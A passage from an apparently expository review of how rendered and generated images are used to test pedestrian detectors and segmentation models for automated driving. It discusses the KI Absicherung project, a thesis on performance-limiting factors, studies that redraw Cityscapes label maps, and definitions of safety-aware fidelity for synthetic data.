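A developer cannot tell what to fix from a miss rate of 11 per cent alone. With metadata, the developer can make a table with one row for each pedestrian, recording whether the detector found or missed the person, along with properties such as distance, brightness and how much of the person is hidden. The developer can then sort the rows by one property, divide them into bands and calculate the miss rate in each. If the rate jumps in one band, the developer can check what those images have in common.

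Researchers in the project did this with an interactive tool and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. They plotted the size of each pedestrian in the image against the overlap between the predicted and the true pixels. People who appeared larger generally scored better, but some scored poorly. An analyst selected those points on the plot, opened the images and found that some showed people on bicycles. This led to a failure-finding claim, the hypothesis that the model handles cyclists badly, which anyone can test with new photographs of cyclists.

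The method has two weaknesses. First, combining conditions soon leaves few examples in each group. Three skies, three sun positions and three grades of wetness already make 27 groups, before the people are divided by distance or occlusion. More rendered images would help with this. Second, a table of this kind cannot separate the effects of properties that vary together, however many images there are. Smajić found the lowest scores under a clear sky and scores about 5 per cent higher under a partly clouded one, and he suspects that some other factor is responsible. If scenes with a low sun mostly had clear skies, for example, an effect of the sun would appear in the table as an effect of the sky. A renderer could show whether the sky is responsible by drawing the same street twice and changing only the sky.

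A detector may do badly in fog because fog hides people, or because its training data contained hardly any fog. Smajić therefore counts a factor as performance-limiting only if certain values of it coincide with a clear drop in performance that a shortage of training examples does not directly explain. He judged this by eye, from graphs that show the performance curve and the distribution of the training data together.

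### Six detectors on rendered and real streets

The thesis covers 21 possible factors and six detectors. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN work in two stages, proposing regions of the image and then classifying them. RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD300 do both in one pass. Smajić trained all six on 56,161 rendered images and tested them on the 145,518 described above. He then trained five further on 2,700 real images from CityPersons, the benchmark of German street photographs, and tested those five on another 500. Keypoint R-CNN needs labels for body joints, which CityPersons lacks, so he tested it only on rendered images.

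He also changed the standard scoring. A miss counts only if the person is within 50 metres and not too heavily crowded by other people in the image. A predicted box needs an IoU of only 0.25 with the true box, half the usual value, because detectors often misjudge where the hidden part of a body ends. For each detector, he chose the confidence threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms on a separate set of images. The miss rates below are calculated from the recall figures in the thesis.

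| Detector | Miss rate on rendered images | Miss rate on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 10.6% | 19.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 11.2% | 19.8% |
| Keypoint R-CNN | 11.2% | not tested |
| FCOS | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| RetinaNet | 14.6% | 24.6% |
| SSD300 | 31.9% | 44.2% |

The five detectors rank in the same order on both sets. The differences among the top three are too small for 500 real images to confirm, but RetinaNet is clearly behind them and SSD300 is far behind all the others. This is modest support for a comparative claim, because SSD300, which is about six times as fast as the next fastest detector, is so much weaker that almost any test would put it last.

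Every detector's absolute miss rate was 1.4 to 1.8 times as high on the real images as on the rendered ones, so the rendered rate would not have been an upper bound for any of them. This factor does not measure the simulation-to-reality gap, because the detectors had trained on twenty times as many rendered images as real ones, the two sets show different scenes, and the second round of training had changed the weights. To measure the gap, Smajić would have had to run the same trained detector, unchanged, on both kinds of image.

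### Which factors agreed

For 14 of the 21 factors, Smajić could compare rendered and real images. He graded the severity of each one on both sets:

| Factor | Rendered | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the image inside the box | high | high |
| Occlusion | high | high |
| Edge strength along the person's outline | high | high |
| Width of the box relative to its height | high | high |
| Height of the box | medium | high |
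| Edge strength of the background | medium | medium |
| Distance | medium | medium |
| Edge strength of the whole image | low | low |
| Contrast of the whole image | none | none |
| Contrast to background | none | none |
| Brightness of the whole image | none | none |
| Number of visible pixels | none | high |
| Crowdedness | medium | none |
| Brightness of the person | low | none |

Eleven of the 14 factors have the same verdict on both sets, eight as limiting and three as harmless, and the other three have opposite verdicts. If the verdicts on the two sets were unrelated, about eight of the 14 would still agree by chance, because most factors on each list count as limiting. The table also contains fewer than 14 separate comparisons, because distance, box height and visible pixels all largely describe how big a person appears.

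The best-supported agreement between the rendered and real images is that recall falls when a person's outline has little contrast with the background. Smajić subtracts a thinned copy of the person's pixel mask from a thickened copy, which leaves a narrow rim around the body. He then averages how sharply the brightness changes from pixel to pixel along this rim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.1, as when a dark coat merges into a dark wall, recall drops by about 50 per cent on both kinds of image. Both training sets contain plenty of such people, so a lack of training examples does not explain the drop.

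Entropy measures how varied the grey values inside the box are:

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} P_k \log_2 P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of pixels with grey value $k$. Entropy ranges from 0 for a uniformly grey patch to 8 for a patch in which all 256 grey values are equally common. Detection improves with entropy on both sets. On the rendered images, detection falls to zero at the lowest entropy values, though Smajić notes that the training data contain too few such people to conclude much about them.

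Other agreements are weaker than the table suggests. The formula for contrast to background compares how much the grey values vary within the person and within the background, not how much the two differ in brightness. A uniformly black figure in front of a uniformly white wall would therefore score zero, so we can learn little about how visible people are from the measure's lack of effect on either set. The shape of the box counts as a limiting factor on both sets, but this fits poorly with Smajić's own definition of the term, because he attributes at least part of the drop to a shortage of unusual shapes in the training data.

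The agreement on occlusion depends partly on the rendered data. CityPersons does not record how much of each person is hidden, so Smajić estimated it with a formula:

$$o = 0.114 + 3.51\cdot10^{-6}A - 9.08\cdot10^{-6}V + 0.719\,r + 0.199\,c$$

$A$ is the area of the full-body box in pixels, $V$ is the number of visible pixels of the person, and $r$ and $c$ are the shares of rows and columns in the box that contain no part of the person. He fitted the five numbers to millions of rendered pedestrians, for whom the simulation had recorded the true value. On other rendered pedestrians the estimate was off by 0.096 on average, and he leaves open how well it works on real ones. A fully visible person who fills half of a 40-by-100-pixel box gets a value of 0.11 instead of 0. The curves also differ in shape. On rendered images, most detectors perform well until about 40 per cent of the body is hidden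 and fail almost completely beyond 90 per cent, whereas on real images performance declines roughly steadily as soon as any of the body is hidden. A developer who relied on the rendered curve might conclude that a detector will reliably find a person who is 30 per cent hidden.

Distance is the most worrying of the factors on which the rendered and real sets agree. It is graded "medium" on both, and on both, people near the 50-metre limit are hard to find. But close to the camera, the detectors do worse on rendered people and best on real ones. Smajić calls this an interesting divergence and gives no cause. Nearby rendered people may more often stand partly outside the picture, which lowered recall by 10 to 20 per cent in the rendered tests. Whatever the cause, the rendered set is misleading about the people whom the car has the least time to avoid, and a table with one grade per factor does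 not show this.

### Which factors did not agree, and which had no real test

Crowdedness is the sum of the fractions of a person's bounding box that other people's boxes cover, with less weight for boxes of very different size. Someone whose box is 40 per cent covered by one neighbour's box of equal size has a value of 0.4. At that value, recall is more than 30 per cent lower on the rendered images, with no clear effect on CityPersons. The highest values occur only in the rendered set, which contains denser crowds.

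The brightness of the person shows a similar pattern. Recall falls by over 30 per cent for very bright rendered people, such as someone in full sun, but stays level for real ones. The 500 photographs may be too few to reveal the effect, or the renderer may make sunlit people look wrong. Smajić prefers the first explanation and accepts brightness as a limiting factor for neural networks in general, because the effect appears on more than 145,000 rendered images. But the number of images doesn't affect whether the renderer handles sunlight correctly.

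The third disagreement is in the opposite direction. The number of visible pixels hardly mattered on the rendered images but mattered greatly on the real ones, for every detector except FCOS. A search confined to the rendered set would have missed this weakness, even though that set certainly included people with few visible pixels.

CityPersons consists of daytime recordings and has no record of the weather, so seven factors have no counterpart in the real data. These include the conditions for which developers most want synthetic data. Heavy fog lowered performance by over 50 per cent, and a low sun or a wet road by about 10 per cent each. Smajić lists 16 confirmed factors. Eight have support from both sets and one only from the real set. The other seven have support only from rendered images, and two of these, crowdedness and the brightness of the person, showed no clear effect in the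 real test.

The eight shared factors may partly reflect how the detectors were trained. Those that Smajić tested on real photographs had started from weights trained on rendered images, and may have kept some weaknesses from that training. A detector trained only on photographs might have different weaknesses. The thesis shows that a given type of network, trained in these two ways, tends to perform poorly under similar conditions. A safety case needs more specific evidence that the finished detector fails on the road under the same conditions in which it fails on rendered images.

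### Where rendered evidence enters the safety argument

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) describes the project's approach as risk-based. Engineers analyse the risks, derive safety goals and requirements from them, and build an assurance case (also called a safety case) from evidence that the requirements are met.

The detector's requirements are written as a contract that lists what the detector guarantees and what it may assume about the rest of the car. It may assume, for instance, that the quality of the camera signal is known and that a later component compares its output with radar, lidar and earlier frames. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague a guarantee, so engineers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover. A numerical target could be a "remaining accuracy rate"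 of 95 per cent, with the errors spread equally over all scenarios. This rate is the share of inputs on which the detector is both right and confident above a set threshold, such as 70 per cent.

The search by metadata can show whether errors are spread equally, which an average cannot. All six of Smajić's detectors do far worse in heavy fog than in clear air, so they would fail this part of the target. Rendered images are strong evidence here, because a requirement that a detector violates so badly in simulation needs attention whatever the exact figure is on the road.

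The project sorts its evidence into four categories: the failure rate on test data; the search for typical weaknesses of neural networks, such as sensitivity to small disturbances; evidence that measures taken during development worked; and evidence that monitoring during the drive works. Rendered images can contribute to all four, as test data, as material for the search, as training data that fill gaps in coverage, or as unfamiliar inputs for testing a monitor.

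The project's engineers consider a measured failure rate unlikely to be statistically meaningful on its own, because neural networks can react abruptly to small changes in input and only a tiny part of the possible inputs can be tested. The other categories have to justify extending the result from the tested images to everything the contract covers. The engineers also note that a metric is only as valid as the dataset used to compute it.

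This extension has to include the transfer from rendered to real images, but it combines two steps that need different support. The first is from the people in the test set to other people the same renderer could have drawn, and the project supports it by measuring how well the data cover the relevant conditions. The second is from rendered people to real ones. Better coverage does not support this step, because the renderer could draw every combination of fog, distance and pose and still get the look of fog wrong. None of the four categories specifically covers the second step, whereas AMLAS requires developers to address it.

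The division of labour has the same gap. Four kinds of specialist work on each piece of evidence: one develops the method, one designs the tests, a data engineer manages the data, and a safety engineer decides whether the results are valid. The data engineer has to check whether the dataset is large and varied enough for the planned test. Nobody is explicitly assigned to check whether a detector reacts to rendered people as it does to real ones, so the safety engineer would have to think of it.

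Some of the project's methods start from photographs, which avoids most of the problem of transferring results from synthetic images to real ones. To test robustness, its researchers recommend real recordings of disturbances such as bad weather, together with artificial noise, blur and colour shifts. In one example, they use an image filter to add rain to Cityscapes pictures. The street and the people are real, so the only argument needed is that results with artificial rain carry over to real rain.

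Measurements support the transfer for a few conditions, most convincingly for weak outlines, and only as evidence of which conditions are hard. For fog, wet roads and low sun, the transfer is an assumption. The direction of the effect is plausible, since fog makes people harder to see in any camera, but there is no evidence for its size. This work does not establish a miss rate for real streets, and SynPeDS could not have supplied one because its makers deliberately included difficult scenarios.

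### An example of a method

The project's own descriptions suggest a reply to much of this criticism, namely that nobody offered the rendered tests as grounds for putting a car on the road. In *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, Blank, Hüger and colleagues (2022) give the project's aim as industrial consensus on a method, with pedestrian detection as the example. The Munich research institute fortiss, which contributed to the work, likewise describes an "exemplary argumentation and process chain" on its *KI Absicherung* page. The partners wanted to show how carmakers could organise such an argument and to bring the result into standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. Stauner and colleagues write that the data do "not claim to be complete or free of bias" and serve to study coverage and distribution.

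Other statements go further. Fraunhofer IKS's announcement of the final event says the chain of reasoning covers the "safeguarding and release" of AI modules, though it too calls the chain exemplary. Schwalbe describes the project's vision as making the safety of such modules provable.

The reply is fair about the dataset, and a research project shouldn't be faulted for not approving a vehicle, but it is less convincing about the method. Anyone who uses the method with rendered data will have to argue that the results hold on real streets, and the example leaves this step out. A carmaker can replace SynPeDS with better images, but it would have to work out that argument itself.

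Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor project with three use cases of increasing complexity, which again use a pedestrian detector but now with both real and synthetic data. *Trustworthy autonomy*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), puts the project's budget at 34.5 million euros over three years. DLR's tasks include evaluating data quality, particularly with regard to domain adaptation, the attempt to make data or models from one source, such as a renderer, work for another, such as a camera.

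## Redrawing Cityscapes to check whether test results transfer

KI Absicherung left open whether a network reacts to synthetic people as it does to real ones. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure this. The researchers, from Fraunhofer IAIS, Volkswagen, its software subsidiary CARIAD and the University of Wuppertal, tested a segmentation model instead of a detector.

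### Two steps through one generator

The method starts from label maps, which Cityscapes supplies for its street photographs. In a label map, each pixel holds a class, such as "person" or "road", instead of a colour. A generative model trained on many photographs and their maps fills in each map with plausible colours and textures. The result is a second picture of the same street, with people and cars in the same places but with invented clothes, faces and paintwork. The photograph and the redrawn picture form a pair with the same correct labels, so the tester can run the segmentation model on both and compare the results pair by pair.

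In the second step, a driving simulator supplies label maps of scenes that nobody has photographed, such as a child running into the road. The tester passes only these maps, not the simulator's own pictures, through the same generator. A label map contains no light, texture or camera noise, so a simulated map should differ from a real one much less than a simulated picture differs from a photograph. The argument is that if the model behaves similarly on the photographs and their redrawn versions, its results on the redrawn simulator scenes should also hold on real streets. Rosenzweig and colleagues write that the test then "bypasses" the difference between synthetic and real data.

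Almost all of the experiment's components already existed. The model under test was HRNet, a segmentation network trained on the Cityscapes training images to distinguish 19 classes. The generator was vid2vid, which turns a sequence of label maps into a video and was also trained on Cityscapes. The CARLA simulator supplied 100 random scenes of about 140 images each.

For the first step, the team redrew the 500 Cityscapes validation images that have hand-made labels. But vid2vid is designed for consecutive video frames, and the labelled images often jump from one moment to another. The team therefore also used another network to label 15,000 frames that follow each other more smoothly, and redrew those. The pictures improved, but the labels became less trustworthy, because the labelling network is a stronger relative of HRNet. Suppose both networks miss a woman standing in deep shade. The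 machine-made map then leaves her out, the generator draws an empty pavement, and HRNet's answer counts as correct on both the photograph and the redrawn picture. Such pairs increase the measured agreement and hide the people a safety test should find. As with SMIRK's scripted runs, the 15,000 frames also amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent tests.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The simplest of the three checks compares scores. For one class, such as persons, the score of an image is the IoU of the pixels that the model labels as persons and the pixels that really belong to persons. If $x_i$ is the score on the $i$-th redrawn image and $y_i$ the score on its photograph, the correlation coefficient is

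$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It equals 1 if all the pairs lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if the scores have no linear relation.

The correlation was about 0.7 for persons and for cars, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. For the mean IoU of the whole image, it was 0.403 on the 500 hand-labelled pairs and 0.457 on the 15,000 others. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.7 means that the redrawn versions put two randomly chosen images in the right order of difficulty about 75 per cent of the time. At 0.40 to 0.46, the figure is about 64 per cent, and chance alone would give 50 per cent.

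Some of this agreement would exist no matter how badly the generator drew people, because both pictures in a pair have the same layout, and people who are small or partly hidden are hard to segment in either. A tester could predict some of the difficulty from the label map alone, for instance by counting the pixels labelled as people. The study includes no such baseline, so it does not show how much of the 0.7 is due to the redrawn pictures.

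The person score is also computed over pixels, so it doesn't measure how many people the model misses. If one pedestrian covers 20,000 pixels and another covers 400, a model that labels the first perfectly and misses the second still has an IoU of 0.98. A correlation between such scores mostly reflects how well the model outlines people who appear large in the image, but a braking system also has to detect those who appear small.

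### Errors of a different kind

Two images can have the same score for different reasons, so the next check measures what the model mistakes each class for. For every image and class, the tester calculates the share of the class's true pixels that the model assigned to each label. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 700 of them person, 200 rider and 100 building, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaging these shares over all images gives an error profile for each class, which the tester can compare between the photographs and the redrawn pictures.

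The profiles differed, and Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that errors do not always transfer. On the 15,000 machine-labelled pairs, the profiles were fairly similar for classes that cover large areas, such as road, pavement, building and sky, and the researchers suggest that the synthetic data may suit tests of only some classes. They do not list persons among the similar classes, despite the correlation of 0.7. The profiles also weight every error equally, so confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist counts as much as confusing a pedestrian with the road. A definition of fidelity based on safety-relevant errors would treat these two errors differently.

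In the last check, the team tested whether a simple classifier could use HRNet's output alone to distinguish photographs from redrawn pictures. They described each connected patch in the output with 35 numbers, including its size, the raggedness of its outline, and the model's uncertainty inside it and along its edge. The classifier learned rules from 80 per cent of the patches, and the team tested them on the rest. If no rule had worked, HRNet would have been behaving the same way on both kinds of picture, at least in the respects these numbers measure.

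The rules worked well, and the most effective ones needed only a single condition. For the 500 hand-labelled pairs they mostly concerned the edges of patches, perhaps because vid2vid has trouble drawing boundaries. The rules were less accurate on the better-looking pictures from the 15,000 frames. Differences between the model's output on redrawn pictures and on photographs need not matter for a safety test, since a model can be slightly less sure about the outline of every redrawn pedestrian and still find them all. But the rules became more accurate on average when the team kept only patches that were complete errors, with no overlap with the true class. It is therefore easier to tell redrawn pictures from photographs by the model's failures than by its output in general, which weakens claims that tests on redrawn pictures find the failures that would occur on photographs.

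### Perfect correlation with the wrong miss rate

A high correlation leaves room for a large error in the miss rate itself. In this invented example, a model misses pedestrians in five places, and the rate on the real photographs is always 8 percentage points higher than on the redrawn ones:

| Place | Miss rate, redrawn | Miss rate, real |
|---|---|---|
| Wide avenue | 1% | 9% |
| Road junction | 3% | 11% |
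| Bus stop | 4% | 12% |
| School gate | 6% | 14% |
| Street market | 11% | 19% |
| Average | 5% | 13% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, because the formula subtracts each column's average before comparing them. It would still be 1 if every real rate were three times the redrawn one. The redrawn images put the five places in the right order, so they support the comparative claim that the market is harder than the avenue. But if the requirement is a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the model passes on the redrawn images and fails on the real ones.

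With paired images, a tester can measure the offset and correct for it, and a strong correlation can help make an estimate of the real miss rate more precise. Simulator scenes have no real counterpart, so applying the correction to them means assuming that the offset stays the same. Rosenzweig and colleagues tested only HRNet, so their correlations are about which images are harder for that network, not which of two networks is better.

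The paper says in a footnote that, for testing, a robust correlation "can only be seen as a qualitative indicator of transferability". But elsewhere it treats the average score on the redrawn simulator scenes as a first proxy for performance on matching real scenes. That would be a rate claim, which the correlation cannot support.

### Whether the second step avoids the gap

HRNet reached a mean IoU of 0.196 on the redrawn CARLA scenes, about 0.07 lower than on the 500 redrawn Cityscapes images. The two averages may not be fully comparable, because CARLA does not supply all 19 classes. The result varied with the choice of video sequences, and Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that the contents of the difficult ones might point to weaknesses in the model. Scores on those sequences could also be low because vid2vid drew them badly. One of the redrawn CARLA pictures contains a meaningless shape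 that looks almost like a stop sign.

Researchers who build generators routinely attribute low scores to the generated pictures rather than to the model that labels them. *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts for Higher Text-Image Correspondence in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) also runs a pretrained HRNet on generated Cityscapes scenes, but uses the mean IoU to grade how well the pictures match their label maps. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) does the same with a detector on a regenerated version of nuScenes, another set of street recordings. A low score on a redrawn picture can therefore come from the model or the generator. In the first step, the photograph helps show which, because a model that labels the photograph correctly and fails on the redrawn version has probably received a poor picture. This check is unavailable in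 the second step, which has no photograph.

The argument for the second step needs the generator to work equally well on real and simulated label maps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Generative AI for Sim2Real in Driving Data Synthesis*, provide a fairly direct test. They redrew the 500 Cityscapes validation images with three generators, and then 500 label maps from SHIFT, a dataset made with CARLA. Pix2pixHD and OASIS are generative adversarial networks, in which one network draws pictures and another learns to spot the fakes. ControlNet steers a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. The segmentation model OneFormer, which had a mean IoU of 83.0 per cent on the original photographs, scored as follows:

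| Generator | From Cityscapes label maps | From CARLA label maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2pixHD | 73.9% | 18.8% |
| OASIS | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| ControlNet | 61.9% | 34.1% |

The first column repeats the comparison of paired images with newer tools, including a diffusion model. The offset from the real score ranges from 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the generator. Zhao and colleagues report only average scores, not the correlation between individual pairs, so the study does not show whether a diffusion model preserves the order of difficulty better than vid2vid did.

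The second column is a serious problem for the bypass. Pix2pixHD came within 10 points of the real score on Cityscapes maps but lost 55 more when the maps came from the simulator. A tester who approved it after the first step would then have used pictures that were mostly blurred and distorted. ControlNet also moved from last on the real maps to narrowly first on the simulated ones. Some of the drop may come from the scenes, since the SHIFT sample shows highways, suburbs and villages instead of city centres, and the study gives no score for CARLA's original pictures. But the images are visibly damaged, so the scenes probably don't explain the whole drop.

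Zhao and colleagues suspect that the adversarial networks work less well with a simulator's labels because the outlines are subtly different. People drew the Cityscapes labels by hand, with small inaccuracies, whereas a simulator's labels are exact to the pixel. The networks also make mistakes where objects overlap. In one scene they drew a large, partly hidden truck as part of the cars around it. If a segmentation model then labels those pixels "car", it has described the picture correctly, but the test records an error.

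Simulated maps also differ from real ones in content. *Towards Pragmatic Semantic Image Synthesis for Urban Scenes* (2023) reports that two generators trained to turn scenes from the video game GTA V into Cityscapes-like photographs often put trees or buildings where the sky should be. Cityscapes images contain much less sky on average than the game images, and the generators imitated the real proportions without preserving the layout. *SimGen* (2024) calls it naive to feed a simulator's maps directly into an image generator, because simulators have a limited stock of objects and miss much of the variation in the real world.

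The generator may also make the images too easy. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a land-use segmentation model had a mean IoU of 0.465 on real images but 0.524 on images generated from real label maps, because the generated images were smoother and more typical of their class. When the label maps were also generated, the score fell to 0.440. The same image generator therefore produced scores above or below the real-image score, depending on the source of the label maps. For pedestrians, images that are too easy would be more dangerous than images that are too hard, because the measured miss rate would be too low.

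### What the label map leaves out

The random CARLA scenes varied in weather and lighting, but label maps contain no information about either. A pedestrian has the same outline at noon as at midnight in the rain, so vid2vid would draw both in the usual Cityscapes style. In this form, the method cannot test perception in fog, on wet roads or in low sun, conditions for which KI Absicherung lacked real data.

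The map also labels people as "person" without describing their appearance. SMIRK's filter rejected a construction worker because he looked unlike the people in its training images. A generator trained on Cityscapes would tend to fill his outline with ordinary clothes, so the test would miss this weakness. HRNet was trained on the same photographs as vid2vid, so the generated people resemble those in its training data. This helps in testing whether an unusual arrangement of people and cars causes errors, because their appearance stays familiar. But good results are only weak evidence that the model can recognise people who look unusual, and the measured agreement might not hold for a model trained on other photographs.

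Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, use the second step without first comparing paired images. A search program moves a virtual car around a simulated town, Pix2pixHD redraws the car's camera view from its label map, and the program looks for places where a segmentation model does badly at finding other cars. They deliberately train Pix2pixHD on the tested model's own dataset. They acknowledge that a redrawn picture may not match its map, for example because a car is missing, and that only a person can reliably check this.

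Since nobody can inspect every picture, their program discards any redrawn image on which the car IoU is more than 0.1 lower than on the simulator's original. This removes many faulty pictures, but it may also remove genuine failures by the model. If a realistic reflection on a windscreen confuses the model but the simulator's plain windscreen does not, the program discards the redrawn image as faulty, even though the purpose of redrawing the scene is to find such failures.

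Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, used a better safeguard in their tests of car detectors. They generated each of 1,200 scenes nine times with different random starting points and used the median result, so one badly generated image could not produce a failure on its own. They also checked the effect of occlusion using composites of real photographs, in which they cut out two cars and moved one in front of the other. The rank correlation between the synthetic and composite results was 0.91. This comparison covers only cars seen from the side, and Boreiko and colleagues note that no existing real dataset matches their full scenes.

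For the simulator step, such a dataset would need photographs of streets that someone had also rebuilt in a simulator. Virtual KITTI 2, which *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses to compare real and simulated images, copies real recordings frame by frame. A tester could pass label maps from such a copy through the generator and compare the model's results on the redrawn pictures with its results on the original photographs. That would test the whole chain from simulator to redrawn picture, which the first step alone does not do.

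### Ranking forty models by redrawn weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) uses text prompts to generate some of the missing conditions. The researchers trained ControlNet on Cityscapes and used it to redraw the validation images with instructions such as "in snow" or "in night". They then tested 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the redrawn images and on real recordings of fog, night, rain, snow and Indian roads. The real recordings show different streets, so the study correlates the models' average scores rather than comparing paired images. The correlation indicates whether a model that does well in synthetic snow also does well in real snow.

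With the standard generator, the correlation was 0.85 for night and snow and 0.86 for rain. The night figure was more than twice the correlation that Loiseau and colleagues obtained from the models' scores on the original daytime photographs. For fog, the redrawn images did no better than the originals (0.77 against 0.78), although a larger generator raised the figure to 0.89. About 500 synthetic images were enough for a stable result.

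These are good results for comparing models, but they are weaker for people. For persons, the correlation was 0.52 in rain, 0.56 in fog, 0.69 in snow and 0.72 at night, and for riders it was between 0.27 and 0.55 in the same conditions. A developer who picked a model for its overall score in synthetic rain would have less reason to expect it to be the best at finding pedestrians. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which studies artificial disturbances of photographs, reports a similar problem with averages, in that synthetic and real results correlate strongly overall but only weakly for fog and brightness.

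The 40 models also range from small networks to large modern ones, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Choosing between two strong candidates is harder. Loiseau and colleagues recommend the method as a first filter to remove weak prototypes before expensive tests on real data, where a wrong absolute score does little harm. They can also imagine generated images one day replacing real validation data altogether. That would require accurate absolute scores, which neither a correlation across models nor one across images can establish.

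## Judging synthetic images by the errors they provoke

The Cityscapes comparison gave every error the same weight. Chih-Hong Cheng, Paul Stöckel and Xingyu Zhao separate dangerous errors from harmless ones in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024). They call a synthetic image faithful if the model under test makes the same dangerous errors on it as on a real image of the same scene. Zhao's group at the University of Warwick later also required the model to rely on the same parts of the scene in both images. The researchers tested both criteria on KITTI, a set of German street recordings, but never on a dedicated pedestrian detector.

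### Four ways to match a real image

The definitions start from a scenario description, which lists attributes and their values, for example "a pedestrian close ahead, a pedestrian 200 metres away, rain". A generator turns the description $sd$ into a synthetic image $x^s$. $RW(sd)$ is the set of all real images that fit the same description. Nobody can collect them all, so a tester has to use whichever ones a recorded dataset contains. If $f$ is the model under test, the synthetic image has one of the four kinds of fidelity when at least one real image $\tilde{x}$ in $RW(sd)$ meets the corresponding condition:

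$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{input value:}\quad & D_{\text{in}}(x^s,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{in}}\\
\text{latent feature:}\quad & D_{\text{lf}}(f^{l}(x^s),f^{l}(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{\text{lf}}\ \text{ for every chosen layer } l\\
\text{output value:}\quad & D_{\text{out}}(f(x^s),f(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{\text{out}}\\
\text{safety-aware:}\quad & f(x^s)\equiv_s f(\tilde{x})
\end{aligned}
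$$

Each $D$ is a distance, and each $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. Input-value fidelity compares pixels and does not depend on the model. Latent-feature fidelity compares the numbers that a neural network computes in its intermediate layers, and output-value fidelity compares its final outputs.

For safety-aware fidelity, the tester rewrites the model's output as a scenario description and keeps only the attributes that would be dangerous to get wrong. At low speed, missing the pedestrian 200 metres away is not dangerous, so the tester leaves that pedestrian out. Suppose the detector finds neither person in the photograph but finds the nearby one in the synthetic image. The value for the nearby pedestrian is then 0 in one description and 1 in the other, so this photograph does not make the synthetic image faithful. A synthetic image can be faithful even if the model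 does badly on it. If the detector misses the nearby pedestrian in both images, they match in this sense, even if it finds the distant one in only one of them.

### Why similar pixels guarantee so little

Cheng and colleagues prove a short lemma showing when similar pixels guarantee similar outputs. A model is locally robust around a synthetic image $x^s$ with radius $\varepsilon_r$ if its output changes by no more than $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ for every image within that distance of $x^s$. If a real image of the same scene lies within $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ of $x^s$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ is no larger than $\varepsilon_r$, then the real image is within the radius and the model's outputs for the two images differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$.

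Outside that region the lemma guarantees nothing, and the region can be tiny. Adversarial examples show this, because they change a network's answer with alterations too slight for people to notice. Current generators make much larger errors. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, the most accurate of ten generators still differed from the images it had learned to imitate by an average of 9 per cent of the brightness range per pixel, and those images were renderings, not photographs. The lemma explains what photorealism would have to achieve, but it is unlikely to certify any synthetic image that a developer would use.

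Similarity scores might still be useful as a rough guide. In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of them on 21 dataset variants from driving, industry, farming, aerial photography and medicine. They calculated how well each score tracked the published results for these variants, usually the accuracy on real images of a model trained on the synthetic ones. The best score for appearance was LPIPS, which compares how a pretrained network represents two images. It had a correlation of 0.585 with the results, which corresponds to about a third of their variation. The best score for structure was LoFTR, which counts the points a program can match between two images, with a correlation of 0.545.

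Even these correlations depend heavily on which datasets are compared. Without the four variants that show metal industrial parts, the correlation fell to 0.16 for LoFTR and 0.27 for LPIPS. Bartkowiak and colleagues also combined an appearance score with a structure score, and the combination reached a correlation of 0.834 on the data used to fit it. When they fitted it on some groups of datasets and tested it on the others, the typical result was often good, but 19 per cent of the splits gave a negative correlation, meaning that in those splits the combined score tended to rank worse datasets higher.

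Most of these results concern training, which places different demands on synthetic images than testing does. For the six variants of Virtual KITTI 2, the rendered copy of KITTI recordings, the transfer is from real images to synthetic ones. That is closer to a synthetic test, but the combined score ranked these variants only weakly when fitted on the other groups.

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) studied whether quality scores for translated images correlate with the behaviour of vehicle detection and lane-keeping systems. The Warwick group cites their study as evidence that such scores do not track perception consistently. A developer can use similarity scores to spot obviously broken images, but has to run the model on the rest to learn whether it reacts to them as it does to photographs.

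### Ninety photographs and their copies

To try out their definition, Cheng and colleagues removed repetitive scenes from KITTI by hand and picked 90 of the remaining photographs at random. They made three sets of synthetic copies from these photographs, keeping the vehicles and people in place. For one set, they used neural style transfer to give the photographs the look of the CARLA simulator. For the other two, they used ControlNet to generate new images, one set from the outlines in each photograph and the other from a depth map of each scene. They then ran three ready-made detectors on the photographs and the copies.

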